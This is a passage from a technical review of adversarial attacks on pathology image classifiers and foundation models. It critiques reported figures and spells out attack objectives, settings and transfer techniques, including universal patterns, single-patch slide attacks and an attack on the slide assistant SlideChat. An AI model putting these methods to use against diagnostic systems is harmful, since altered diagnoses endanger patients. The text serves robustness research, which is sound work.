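Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer (clear cell, chromophobe and papillary), using slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested both on 249 patients from Aachen. For stomach cancer, they trained on 191 patients to distinguish the intestinal and diffuse subtypes, and tested on 249 patients from Bern. They repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the mean AUROC per patient under PGD.

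| ε | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

In this pipeline, every tile inherits the label of its slide. PGD therefore pushed all the tiles of a slide away from the same class, and averaging their predictions gave no protection.

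An AUROC of 0.000 is worse than guessing. For two classes, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen intestinal slide gets a higher "intestinal" score than a randomly chosen diffuse one. Suppose two intestinal slides score 0.65 and 0.60, and two diffuse slides score 0.45 and 0.40. All four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. The attack uses the true label to decide whether to raise or lower each slide's score. If it lowers both intestinal scores by 0.2 and raises both diffuse scores by 0.2, the intestinal slides score 0.45 and 0.40 and the diffuse ones 0.65 and 0.60. All four pairs are then in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.

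At an AUROC of 0.000, the model's output still separates the two subtypes perfectly, but in reverse order. Random damage to the images would instead push the AUROC towards 0.5. The perturbations added information about the diagnosis because the attacker knew the diagnosis for each image. An attacker who had only the model's predictions would sometimes push a misclassified slide back towards the right answer. If such an attack exactly reversed the order of the ResNet's original scores, the AUROC would fall only to 1 − 0.782 = 0.218.

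The kidney and stomach columns can't show how much more vulnerable the stomach classifier was, because the kidney task has three classes. For the kidney task, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues pooled the scores for all three classes across patients (a micro-average) and measured how often a true class's score exceeds a wrong class's. Suppose an attack leaves every patient with scores of 0.10 for the true subtype, 0.85 for one wrong subtype and 0.05 for the other. The classifier then mislabels every patient, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the true-class score still exceeds half of the wrong-class scores. A value of 0.429 with three classes may therefore reflect a very successful attack.

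The transformer was more robust than the ResNet at each limit. For the kidney task, the p-values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01. The tests used five training runs per network and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call the transformer significantly more robust throughout, but the kidney result at the lowest limit is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. On stomach cancer, where the transformer scored 0.768 before the attack, p was 0.01 or lower at all three limits.

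### An apparent ceiling in the success rates

They also attacked individual kidney tiles with six methods and reported success rates. The main text and the table's note give 450 tiles, but the methods section gives 450 per class, or 1,350 in total. The total is more likely 450, because the percentages reported for the undefended networks all match whole numbers of tiles out of 450, except one that the table gives to a single decimal. That would be an odd coincidence if there were 1,350 tiles.

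At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack and Square Attack reached the same success rate as each other on each of the three networks, which suggests that the way successes were counted, rather than the strength of the attacks, capped the rates.

If the attacks tried to change only correctly classified tiles and the researchers divided the number of successes by all 450 tiles, the highest possible success rate is each network's accuracy on unattacked tiles. That would mean 247 correct tiles for the ResNet, 261 for BiT and 251 for the transformer. Such low accuracy is compatible with an AUROC of 0.960 per patient, because a random tile may contain no tumour and averaging over a patient's tiles removes much of the error. The article does not confirm this inference, but if it is right, AutoAttack was far more successful than it appears from the table.

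| ε | ResNet: reported → of correct tiles | BiT: reported → of correct tiles | Transformer: reported → of correct tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 13.56% → 25% | 19.78% → 34% | 2.00% → 4% |
| 0.00075 | 33.11% → 60% | 44.44% → 77% | 6.44% → 12% |
| 0.0015 | 48.67% → 89% | 56.89% → 98% | 13.33% → 24% |
| 0.1 | 54.89% → 100% | 58.00% → 100% | 55.78% → 100% |

PGD exceeds this ceiling. At ε = 0.1, its success rate on the ResNet was 64.00%, or 288 tiles, which is 41 more than the 247 presumably classified correctly. The definition of success in the methods section could account for the difference. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues count an attack as successful if the "prediction score" changes. Almost any perturbation would change the score, so they presumably mean the predicted label. By that rule, a misclassified tile that switches to the other wrong subtype also counts. PGD would then have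 caused the ResNet to misclassify all 247 correct tiles and switched the label of 41 of the other 203. The same arithmetic works for BiT, with 24 extra tiles, and the transformer, with 23.

So the PGD and AutoAttack columns may not be comparable. At ε = 0.0015, PGD appears to beat AutoAttack on the ResNet, 50.22% to 48.67%, but the extra seven tiles could all have been misclassified before the attack. On BiT, AutoAttack has the higher rate, 56.89% to 45.56%, and the difference is too large to explain this way. A tester who ran only PGD would conclude that BiT resists attacks better than the ResNet, while AutoAttack gives the opposite ranking. One more line in the table, giving each network's accuracy on the 450 unattacked tiles, would have shown how many were misclassified from the start.

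### Do transformers resist attacks better?

In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' experiments, the vision transformer withstood perturbations about three to six times as large as the ResNet did. They describe vision transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust" than convolutional networks and recommend them for pathology products, but this difference is less than one order of magnitude. The factor of six comes from AutoAttack's success rate, which was 13.33% on the transformer at ε = 0.0015 and 13.56% on the ResNet at ε = 0.00025. By AUROC, the factor is closer to three, since the transformer scored 0.908 at ε = 0.00075 and the ResNet 0.919 at ε = 0.00025. At ε = 0.1, if the ceiling is real, AutoAttack made each network misclassify every tile it had originally classified correctly.

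The gap between the ResNet and the transformer is smaller under AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from the image instead of adding a perturbation within ε. At the first of its three settings, AdvDrop succeeded on 68.67% of tiles against the ResNet and 61.56% against the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the type of attack as well as its size.

Two explanations have been proposed for the transformer's resistance. Its gradients were consistently smaller, and its internal features separated the subtypes more clearly, both before and after the attack. Smaller gradients help only if the gap between the logits doesn't shrink with them, since rescaling all the logits leaves a network as easy to fool as before. Small gradients can also hinder a gradient-based attack without making the network more robust, which is called gradient masking. This is unlikely to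 explain the whole difference, because Square Attack uses no gradients and still succeeded less often on the transformer, with 3.11% against 24.00% at ε = 0.0015.

The evidence from the features is weaker. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues plotted the 150 highest-scoring tiles, which are probably among the easiest to classify. Finding that features move less in a network whose predictions change less also partly restates the result, and it doesn't explain why the features move less.

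They considered whether the transformer was more robust because it was larger and had seen more images in pretraining. BiT is also larger than the ResNet and had more pretraining data, yet AutoAttack broke it more often. Size and data volume are therefore not sufficient explanations, but differences in how the developers trained the original networks could still account for the result. To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to train both kinds of network from scratch on the same images, with the same augmentation and regularisation, and then attack both.

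Such rankings can depend on the attack used. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared small medical-image models, all of which lost much of their performance under both PGD and the one-step attack FGSM. A transformer called ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under FGSM, and ABMIL, a model without a transformer that weights the parts of an image by importance, had the worst. Under PGD, ABMIL ranked first and ZACH-ViT second.

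### Foundation models under attack

Nearly all pathology foundation models use the transformer design, so they should be hard to attack if that design protects a classifier by itself. In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tested 23 foundation models on 12 classification datasets, including the colorectal patches. They froze each model, trained a linear classifier on its features and ran five steps of PGD through both, on up to 10,000 test patches per dataset. They report the loss in F1 score, which combines the share of a class's patches that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, and has a maximum of 100.

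At ε = 0.0015, the average drop in F1 score ranged from 33.6 points for the best model, Virchow2, to at least 69.3 for the two worst. Virchow2 fell from 82.7 to roughly 49. MUSK, a vision-language model, fell 69.3 points, from 79.0 to about 10.

These losses come from tiny perturbations. Marza and colleagues apply ε after input normalisation, so with the usual ImageNet constant for red, an ε of 0.0015 equals 0.09 grey levels. Their largest limit, 0.035, equals about 2 grey levels, and they report a strong drop in performance at that limit. The attack ran for only five steps and may not have converged, so worst-case performance could be even lower.

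The benchmark includes models of the same size that were trained differently, so it can separate some factors that the kidney study could not.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining images | F1 points lost at ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 1.1 billion | 12,000 slides | 36.3 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 500,000 slides | 44.2 |
| H-optimus-1 | 1.1 billion | 1 million slides | 58.0 |
| UNI | 307 million | 100,000 slides | 42.8 |
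| DINOv2-L | 307 million | everyday photographs | 64.5 |
| Phikon | 86 million | 6,100 slides | 34.4 |
| Hibou-B | 86 million | 512 million or more tiles | 52.8 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | everyday photographs | 65.8 |

Midnight and the two H-optimus models have the same transformer design, size and training method, yet H-optimus-1 lost 22 points more than Midnight. The two DINOv2 models lost the most in their size groups, which suggests that pretraining on tissue helps. Training on more slides did not reliably help, as seen in the H-optimus models. However, Virchow2 was trained on about twice as many slides as its predecessor, Virchow, and lost less (33.6 against 41.0 points).

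Some of the spread may come from the test itself, because developers normalise their inputs with different constants. Under the same ε, the change in grey levels is more than twice as large for a model that divides by 0.5 as for one that divides by 0.229. The benchmark's main comparison includes no convolutional network, so it can't show that transformers are no better than ResNets. But it does show that a transformer can lose most of its performance to a change far below one grey level, and PLIP, whose image network is also a transformer, failed on every patch at its presumably much larger limit. These results are hard to reconcile with the advice to adopt transformers for "inherent protection".

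Testing a model this way takes little compute. Marza and colleagues needed about 7 hours and 20 minutes per model for all 12 datasets, using a single graphics processor of a type released in 2017.

*MorphGen* (2025) provides less precise evidence. It introduces a training method that directs a network's attention to the shape of nuclei, and its network was more accurate than the alternatives under PGD at all three strengths tested. Such a ranking reflects worst-case robustness only if the tester computes fresh perturbations for each network. If all the networks are tested on images made to fool one of them, the test is easier for the others.

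*The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (2025) concerns whole slides rather than individual patches. White-box attacks on three foundation models altered 0.1% of the patches in each slide, or 10 in 10,000, and lowered accuracy by up to 20%. Changing so few patches could hardly affect the result if the classifier gave every patch equal weight. The attack is more plausible when a classifier weights some patches much more heavily than others, as many slide classifiers do.

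The following table collects the results for perturbations made separately for each image.

| Study | Model and images | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | ResNet-18, breast, 2 classes | PGD, change of at most 0.5 grey levels | 100% success |
| Thota and colleagues | PLIP, colorectal, 9 classes | targeted PGD, 10 steps, ε = 0.3 on an unstated scale | 100% success |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | ResNet-50, kidney, 3 classes | PGD, ε = 0.0015 | AUROC 0.960 → 0.429 |
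| same | transformer, kidney, 3 classes | PGD, ε = 0.0015 | AUROC 0.958 → 0.827 |
| same | ResNet-50, stomach, 2 classes | PGD, ε = 0.0015 | AUROC 0.782 → 0.000 |
| Marza and colleagues | 23 foundation models, 12 datasets | PGD, 5 steps, ε = 0.0015 after normalisation | F1 down by 33.6 to at least 69.3 points |
| *MorphGen* | MorphGen and other networks, cancer patches | PGD at three strengths | MorphGen most accurate at each |
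| *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* | 3 foundation models, 5 datasets | white-box attacks on 0.1% of patches per slide | accuracy down by up to 20% |

### Realistic changes and worst-case changes

Foundation models do much better in tests that imitate changes such as a new scanner, which a hospital is more likely to encounter than an attack. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 under eleven kinds of change, including blur, rotation, JPEG compression and shifts in staining. They report that the foundation models were consistently more robust, though the smaller and older ones (Hibou and the first Phikon) did poorly, as did the ResNets. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer design, because the foundation models were also pretrained on large slide collections.

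The test is not free of adversarial search either. It uses the researchers' own toolbox, which *REET* (2022) describes, to find the most damaging setting of each change within a limit:

maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y), subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

T is the change applied to the image, φ is its settings, φ₀ is the settings that leave the image unchanged, and d is the distance between φ and φ₀. For a rotation, φ is a single angle, so the search has little room to find a weakness, whereas PGD can adjust 150,528 values separately. The toolbox tries random settings for changes such as rotation and compression, and follows the gradient for changes that allow it, such as pixel noise.

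Yajnik and colleagues then average the AUROC over the whole range of perturbation strengths. A score of 1 means that the perturbation never disturbed the ranking.

| Type of change | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noise, brightness, JPEG compression | about 0.4–0.6 |
| Staining and colour | about 0.6–0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | about 0.8–1.0 |

The AUROC should start high at the weakest settings, so an average near 0.4 means it must have fallen well below 0.5 at the strongest ones. Noise unrelated to the diagnosis would push it towards 0.5, whereas a search that uses the true label can reverse the ranking, as in the stomach cancer experiment. The lowest scores therefore probably measure the effect of something close to a PGD attack, and are of little use for predicting the effect of a noisy scanner.

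Models that do well with realistic changes can still do badly under PGD. Yajnik and colleagues place Phikon-v2 among the models most robust to realistic changes and the original Phikon among the weaker ones. Under the PGD attack in *THUNDER*, however, Phikon-v2 lost 45.6 points and the original lost 34.4. Virchow2 and UNI2 did well in both tests.

Marza and colleagues also measured how much each model's features change under 15 ordinary transformations, such as flips, blur and altered staining. The average cosine similarity between original and transformed features was 0.90 for DINOv2-L and 0.77 for Virchow2. Although DINOv2-L's features were steadier, PGD lowered its F1 score by nearly twice as many points. The exact gap in cosine similarity means little, because one model may give all images similar features, so the models don't share a common scale. Even so, the results show that a model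 whose features are steady under ordinary transformations can still be vulnerable to an optimised perturbation.

Yajnik and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence about ordinary variation, because their test did not search for a damaging change. They grouped patches with similar features and tested each classifier on groups it had not seen in training. The average AUROC fell by 0.02 on the colorectal patches and by 0.23 on PanNuke, where the original score was partly due to patients and slides appearing in both the training and test sets. The drop averaged about 0.07 for Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-optimus models, and reached 0.36 among the ResNets and older foundation models. H-optimus-1 was among the more stable models in this test, although five steps of PGD lowered its F1 score by 58 points.

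## Testing one perturbation on many images, unseen models and whole slides

A PGD attack on a single patch requires the attacker to have that exact patch and compute a perturbation for it. With a universal perturbation, the attacker instead computes one pattern from sample images and adds it unchanged to other patches. An attacker who can't read the target model's parameters can compute the pattern on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

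### One pattern for many patches

For a universal perturbation, the loss becomes a sum over the training images, with the same δ in every term:

maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), subject to −ε ≤ δⱼ ≤ ε for every value j

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the images' gradients. Part of each gradient depends on details of that image, such as where its nuclei lie, and these parts mostly cancel. If they are unrelated, averaging over 900 images makes them about 30 times smaller, while any part that all the images share keeps its full size. The attack therefore produces patterns that affect the model in much the same way whatever the tissue.

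In a linear model with score s(x) = w·x + b, every image has the same gradient, so a universal perturbation δ can shift a score as far as an individual one. But it adds the same amount, w·δ, to every score, so a pattern that pushes tumour patches towards normal mucosa also pushes normal patches further into the normal class. At best, the attack makes the model give the same answer for every patch, which leaves accuracy at 50% with two equal classes and 11% with nine. Accuracy can fall below these levels in deep networks because their gradients vary between images, but the levels are still a useful baseline. An individual attack has no such limit because it uses each patch's own label to choose its direction.

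Foote and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for their breast tumour classifier from tumour patches alone, updating it after each image. It changed the prediction to non-tumour for 619 of 702 training patches (88.2%) and for 319 of the 376 test patches that the model had classified correctly (84.8%). The similar rates suggest that the perturbation did not depend on particular training patches.

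Their abstract gives the success rate for "unseen test images" without mentioning that all of them contained tumour. Hiding a tumour is arguably the most harmful use of such a pattern, but pushing every prediction the same way is easier than causing errors in both classes. The paper doesn't report what happened to non-tumour patches. It also gives no size limit for the universal perturbation, only that the altered images showed no visible structural changes, so readers can't compare the 84.8% with results at a known ε.

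### Pushing the features apart

Wang and colleagues wanted a pattern that would disrupt all nine colorectal tissue classes and work on several foundation models. Instead of raising the classification loss, they made each patch's features as different as possible from the originals:

minimise the average of cos(φ(x), φ(x + M ⊙ δ)) over many patches x

Here φ(x) is the foundation model's feature vector, and M is a mask that switches off parts of the pattern. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. Like the squared feature distance, this objective needs no labels.

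They argue that a classification loss exploits one model's decision boundaries, whereas independently trained pathology models represent tissue in similar ways. When they used cross-entropy instead, the pattern worked less well on all the other foundation models. Another, simpler reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the average loss by making a few misclassified patches even more wrong. Cosine similarity can't fall below −1, which limits how much any one patch can contribute.

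Two additions help the pattern transfer. Random masking divides it into 256 tiles of 14 × 14 pixels and adds only 130 of them, chosen at random, at each step. The pattern then can't depend on one particular combination of tiles. Attention dropping changes how the attack computes the gradient. In one attention unit of a vision transformer,

Z′ = A(Z) · Z · W

Z contains the vectors for the small squares of the image, and W is a learned matrix. A(Z) contains the attention weights, which set how much information each square receives from the others. By the product rule, the gradient has one part for the change in the vectors and another for the change in the attention weights. Attention dropping leaves out the second part by treating the attention weights as fixed.

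Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced both techniques for everyday photographs in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. They reason that attention weights are specific to one model, so a perturbation that exploits them fits that model too closely. On 2,000 images, with changes limited to 16 grey levels, leaving out the attention gradients raised the success rate on unseen models from 29.92% to 42.47%. On tissue images, Wang and colleagues found that removing both techniques made the perturbation stronger on the model used to create it but weaker on the others. Removing only random masking gave the worst transfer.

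| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Perturbation limit ε | 20 grey levels |
| Training patches | 900, with 100 from each class |
| Steps | 1,800 (ten passes, five patches per step) |
| Step size | 0.11 grey levels |
| Computing time | about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card |

Training on 1,800, 2,700 or all 100,000 patches brought no significant improvement. The step size mattered more. The chosen step size allowed the 1,800 steps together to move a pixel value from zero to its limit ten times over, or about five times after accounting for masking. Larger steps kept strengthening the attack on the source model, but transfer to other models peaked at this setting and weakened beyond it. A tester who tunes the step size only on the source model may therefore underestimate how well a pattern can transfer.

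The published procedure starts from a pattern of zeros, where the gradient is zero, as it is for the squared feature distance. Rounding errors presumably allow the attack to start anyway. Small random starting values would be better for repeating the experiment.

### How well the pattern transfers

Wang and colleagues made their main pattern on UNI2-h, a vision transformer, and tested it on patches from patients outside the training set. The last column below follows from the accuracies and is a minimum, because the attack may also have corrected some of the model's misclassifications.

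| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correctly classified patches that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (source) | 97.37% | 12.27% | at least 87% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% | at least 73% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% | at least 49% |
| CONCH | 95.6% | 78.9% | at least 17% |

UNI2-h's accuracy fell close to the 11% expected from guessing, while Prov-GigaPath still classified nearly half of the patches correctly. CONCH, a pathology vision-language model that was not among the seven in the main comparison, lost the least accuracy. It fell from 79.1% to 69.8% when classifying patches by comparing them with text prompts such as "An image of {class}".

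Patterns made on each of the other six models also transferred to some degree in every pairing. Wang and colleagues then tried switching the source model every eight steps, choosing at random from a pool of models. With more models in the pool, the patterns transferred more broadly and evenly to models outside it, but each model inside it was damaged less. An attacker who doesn't know which foundation model a product uses would therefore benefit from a large pool.

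A single perturbation applied to every image probably has to be larger than one made for a particular image. Marza and colleagues' attack on individual patches seriously degraded the performance of foundation models at a limit more than 200 times smaller. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they raised ε, but they did not compare universal and individual attacks over the same range of limits.

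The article compares the pattern with FGSM, which reduced accuracy only to 67.2% on UNI2-h and 70.5% on Virchow2. This is a weak benchmark because FGSM took one step per image, while the universal attack took 1,800 steps, and the article doesn't give the size of the FGSM step. The article doesn't compare the pattern with a multi-step PGD attack made for each patch on UNI2-h, with the same limit of 20 grey levels, and then tested on Virchow2. That comparison would show how much the feature objective, masking and attention dropping add to transfer.

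All seven models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison came from a public repository, and they added the pattern to patches that had already been cut, so it always lay in the same position. If someone altered a stored whole-slide image and the software later cut it into patches at different positions, each patch would contain a shifted pattern. They report no test of this. Their tests therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that even proprietary diagnostic systems "can be compromised without access to the model".

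The article suggests that someone could manufacture glass slides or coverslips containing the pattern, but it does not test this attack. The same problem would arise, because the attacker could not control how the pattern lined up with the patches.

### Other datasets and convolutional networks

The pattern made on colorectal patches also worked on other tissue. In a test on six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, Wang and colleagues report accuracy losses of 16.1% to 51.6%, depending on the foundation model. The preprint of the same study, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had given a loss of about 20% for all the models. The published article doesn't explain the change. On LC25000, a set of lung and colon images in five classes, accuracy fell as low as 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On a set of stomach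 cancer images, it fell as low as 14%.

The preprint left convolutional networks for future work, and the published article adds two that are specific to pathology.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KimiaNet | LC25000 | 92.75% | 46.89% |
| KimiaNet | six tumour types | 87.21% | 57.51% |
| CSCO | LC25000 | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| CSCO | six tumour types | 51.03% | 11.59% |

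The pattern therefore also affects models other than transformers. However, Wang and colleagues report their random-noise control only for the foundation models. Convolutional networks may tolerate noise less well, because the ResNets did poorly in Yajnik and colleagues' tests. Testing KimiaNet and CSCO on images with random noise of the same size would show how much of their performance loss came from the optimised pattern.

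### Three levels of generality

Wang and colleagues also compared patterns made for one patch, one tissue class and all classes. An attacker needs the exact digital patch for a patch-specific pattern, only the diagnosis for a class-specific one, and neither for a universal one. They made the patch-specific and class-specific patterns by raising the cross-entropy, and tested all three types on UNI2-h, which had an accuracy of 97.37% before the attacks.

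| Pattern | Accuracy on the patches used to make it | Accuracy on new patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-specific | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| Class-specific | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| Universal | 14.10% | 12.27% |

A pattern made for one patch did almost nothing to others. This was also true of patterns made with a method that targets the features most important to the prediction. Accuracy was 0.8% on the original patches and 89.5% on new ones. Testers concerned about both individual attacks and reusable patterns therefore have to measure each separately, because a high success rate for the first gives little idea of the danger from the second.

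The class-specific pattern lost much of its strength on new patches, while the universal one lost none. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the universal pattern overfitting less because it had to work on more varied images. But the universal pattern was also made with the cosine objective, masking and attention dropping. The paper's tests show that these techniques affect how well a pattern transfers to other models, and they may also affect transfer to new patches. Making class-specific patterns with the same procedure would separate the two explanations.

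By this classification, Foote and colleagues' perturbation is class-specific, since they made it for tumour patches and tested it only on them. A class-specific pattern would be awkward to use on a real slide, which usually contains several kinds of tissue. The attacker would have to label the patches first, or add the tumour pattern to all of them and accept whatever effect it had on the non-tumour patches.

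### A slide-level assistant under attack

Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a model that answers written questions about a slide, to see whether damage to patches affects a whole-slide diagnosis. SlideChat cuts the slide into 224-pixel patches and computes features for each with CONCH (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *SlideChat*). A second network combines the features across the slide, and a language model uses the result to answer the question.

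The universal pattern made on UNI2-h had little effect on CONCH, so for this test Wang and colleagues made a new one on CONCH and added it to the patches of each slide. The experiment therefore measures how far errors spread from a known encoder, not whether the pattern transfers to an unknown one.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-receptor status | 79.3% | 60.6% |
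| Progesterone-receptor status | 70.4% | 61.2% |
| All questions | 54.2% | 49.1% |

The overall loss of 5.1 points is weak support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the disruptions "accumulate" as the model combines patches. It is about the same as the 5.05-point gap between the slide model in *SLICEChat* (2026) and the best earlier slide-level model on a breast biopsy test. To show accumulation, Wang and colleagues would need a larger loss for the slide than for the patches, but they don't report how much the CONCH pattern lowered CONCH's own patch accuracy. The UNI2-h pattern, which they did not optimise for CONCH, lowered it by 16.7 points. The results do show that combining patches did not remove the effect, at least for the receptor questions.

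The attack may have had a larger effect on some questions than the overall figure shows, because SlideChat had little accuracy to lose on others. The article doesn't name the test set, but the receptor questions and the 54.2% accuracy match a set of biopsies from 1,058 breast cancer patients. Chen and colleagues report 54.14% on that set, where random answers would score 24.40%. On three of its seven tasks, they report only 17% to 25%, which an attack can hardly lower. If the tasks carried equal weight, the two receptor questions would account for 27.9 of the 35.7 points lost in total, and the other five would lose an average of about 1.6 points each.

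The receptor results also need a baseline. In another collection, the breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, 600 of 779 are positive for the oestrogen receptor. Always answering "positive" would be 77% accurate there, close to SlideChat's 79.3% before the attack. If the biopsies have a similar mix, the pattern may simply have made SlideChat answer "negative" more often, without destroying much diagnostic information. Separate accuracies for positive and negative patients would show whether this happened.

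### One altered patch in a whole slide

In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Jiashuai Liu, Yingjia Shang and colleagues altered a single randomly chosen patch in each slide, or about 0.1% of the patches. Their perturbation is not universal, since they computed a new one for each slide. The attacker can read the foundation model, including the network that combines the patches, but knows nothing about the diagnostic task. If z is the vector that the model computes for the original slide and ẑ the one for the altered slide, the attack maximises the mean squared difference between them:

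maximise MSE(ẑ, z), changing only the chosen patch and by at most ε

They tested three slide-level foundation models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, on 300 slides per task and averaged the results over four repeats. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-receptor status | 87.6% → 87.4% | 83.3% → 63.2% | 85.6% → 80.8% |
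| Kidney cancer, 3 subtypes | 96.4% → 92.8% | 90.0% → 45.9% | 94.5% → 83.7% |
| Lung cancer, 2 subtypes | 93.1% → 91.6% | 93.1% → 62.2% | 96.2% → 85.9% |
| Tumour in lymph nodes | 84.3% → 55.8% | 95.3% → 47.8% | 98.3% → 43.6% |
| Brain tumour, 12 subtypes | 90.6% → 85.8% | 89.9% → 35.3% | 95.9% → 76.3% |
| IDH gene mutation | 91.1% → 90.0% | 88.6% → 54.5% | 92.0% → 85.2% |

Many of these losses exceed the abstract's worst case of 20%. The largest in the study is 61.65 points, for PRISM on brain tumours under FGSM.

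An effect this large is plausible in a model that computes a weighted sum, z = Σᵢ aᵢφ(xᵢ), with weights aᵢ that depend on the patches. An attack can then change the altered patch's features and also raise its weight. At a weight of 0.5, that patch would supply half of the slide's vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate weakness in the patch encoder from weakness in the network that combines the patches. A simple first step would be to record the altered patch's weight before and after the attack in models that use such weights.

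Altering more patches lowered accuracy more than altering one patch more strongly. On the kidney task, raising ε from 4 to 64 grey levels for a single patch lowered TITAN's accuracy only from 81.7% to 76.4%. Altering eight patches lowered it to 26.8%.

On the lymph node task, the attack probably caused more false alarms than missed cancers. Of the dataset's 399 slides, 160 contain tumour, so a model that called every slide "tumour" would be right 40% of the time, close to TITAN's 43.6% after the attack. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues attacked 16 random patches, one at a time, in each correctly classified slide. These attacks also succeeded more often on normal slides than on tumour slides. This fits the task, since one suspicious patch is enough to make a slide positive, while hiding a tumour may require changing many patches.

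The reported settings are unreliable. The text gives ε as 4 grey levels, but the main results for the attack with momentum match the appendix figures for 16 grey levels to two decimal places. At 4 grey levels, that attack left TITAN with 50.9% accuracy on the lymph node task instead of 42.3%. It is unclear from the article whether the other attacks' results have the same problem.

FGSM also did more damage than the basic iterative method in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The iterative attack may have been poorly tuned, or it may have shifted the slide's vector further without causing more wrong diagnoses. It is also puzzling that FGSM worked, because it computes its only gradient at the unaltered slide, where the gradient of this loss is zero. The code may add a random start that the article leaves out, or rounding errors may have supplied a direction. Until someone checks,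 it is safer to treat the accuracies as evidence that one patch can matter a great deal than as a measure of how robust each model is.

Liu and colleagues rank CHIEF as the most robust model and PRISM as the least, and suggest that larger models are more sensitive to small changes. CHIEF has about 29 million parameters, TITAN 465 million and PRISM 1.2 billion. But the three also differ in training data, training method and how they combine patches, and TITAN lost more accuracy than PRISM on the lymph node task. Marza and colleagues' results for Midnight and H-optimus-1 show that models of equal size can differ widely in robustness.

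## Comparing histopathology with other medical images

Researchers have attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, X-rays, CT scans, skin images and blood smears, as well as H&E images. These image types are hard to rank by vulnerability because the network, the attack and the task usually change along with the image type.

### What a fair comparison needs

Six things have to match before a difference in success rates can count as a difference between kinds of image.

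| What must match | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|
| ε and its scale | 0.02 is 5.1 grey levels for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, but 2.55 for pixels scaled from −1 to 1 |
| Image size | a 512-pixel image gives the attacker five times as many values to change as a 224-pixel one |
| Number of classes | an untargeted attack has one possible wrong label in a two-class task and eight in a nine-class task |
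| Accuracy before the attack | a model that is right 60% of the time can lose at most 60 points |
| Attack strength | one FGSM step may fail where 20 PGD steps succeed |
| Definition of success | a targeted attack usually has a harder job than an untargeted one |

A fair comparison between types of medical image needs the same network, image size and kind of task, as well as the same attacks. Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks on skin, retinal and chest X-ray images, but they used a different network for each, resized the retinal images to 299 pixels and the others to 224, and mixed tasks that had one label per image with tasks that had several.

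In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that PGD almost always succeeded on retinal, chest X-ray and skin images with a limit below 1/255. They contrast this with photographs, which often need more than 8/255. This eightfold gap is a misleading measure of how much easier medical images are to attack, because the medical attacks were untargeted and faced two-class models, whereas the figure for photographs comes from an older study of targeted attacks. In the earlier linear example, the choice of target alone doubled the limit needed for the same patch and model.

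The scale of the medical figure is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to the range −1 to 1, and if they applied ε after rescaling, 1/255 is only half a grey level.

Their other results show the effects of attack strength and the number of classes. At 1/255, FGSM left the skin classifier with 29.98% accuracy, the X-ray classifier with 1.90% and the retinal classifier with 1.15%. Skin images look much harder to attack from these results, but PGD at the same limit reduced all three classifiers to below 0.5%. On chest X-rays, FGSM at 0.3/255 left 16.26% accuracy with two classes, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four, using the same network design and image source. Accuracy before the attack also fell as they added classes, but only from 94% to 84%.

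### One attack on eyes, chests and lymph nodes

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a fair comparison that includes histopathology. The researchers attacked classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and breast cancer metastases in H&E patches of lymph nodes. All their attacks were transfer attacks, made on a separately trained "surrogate" model without querying the target.

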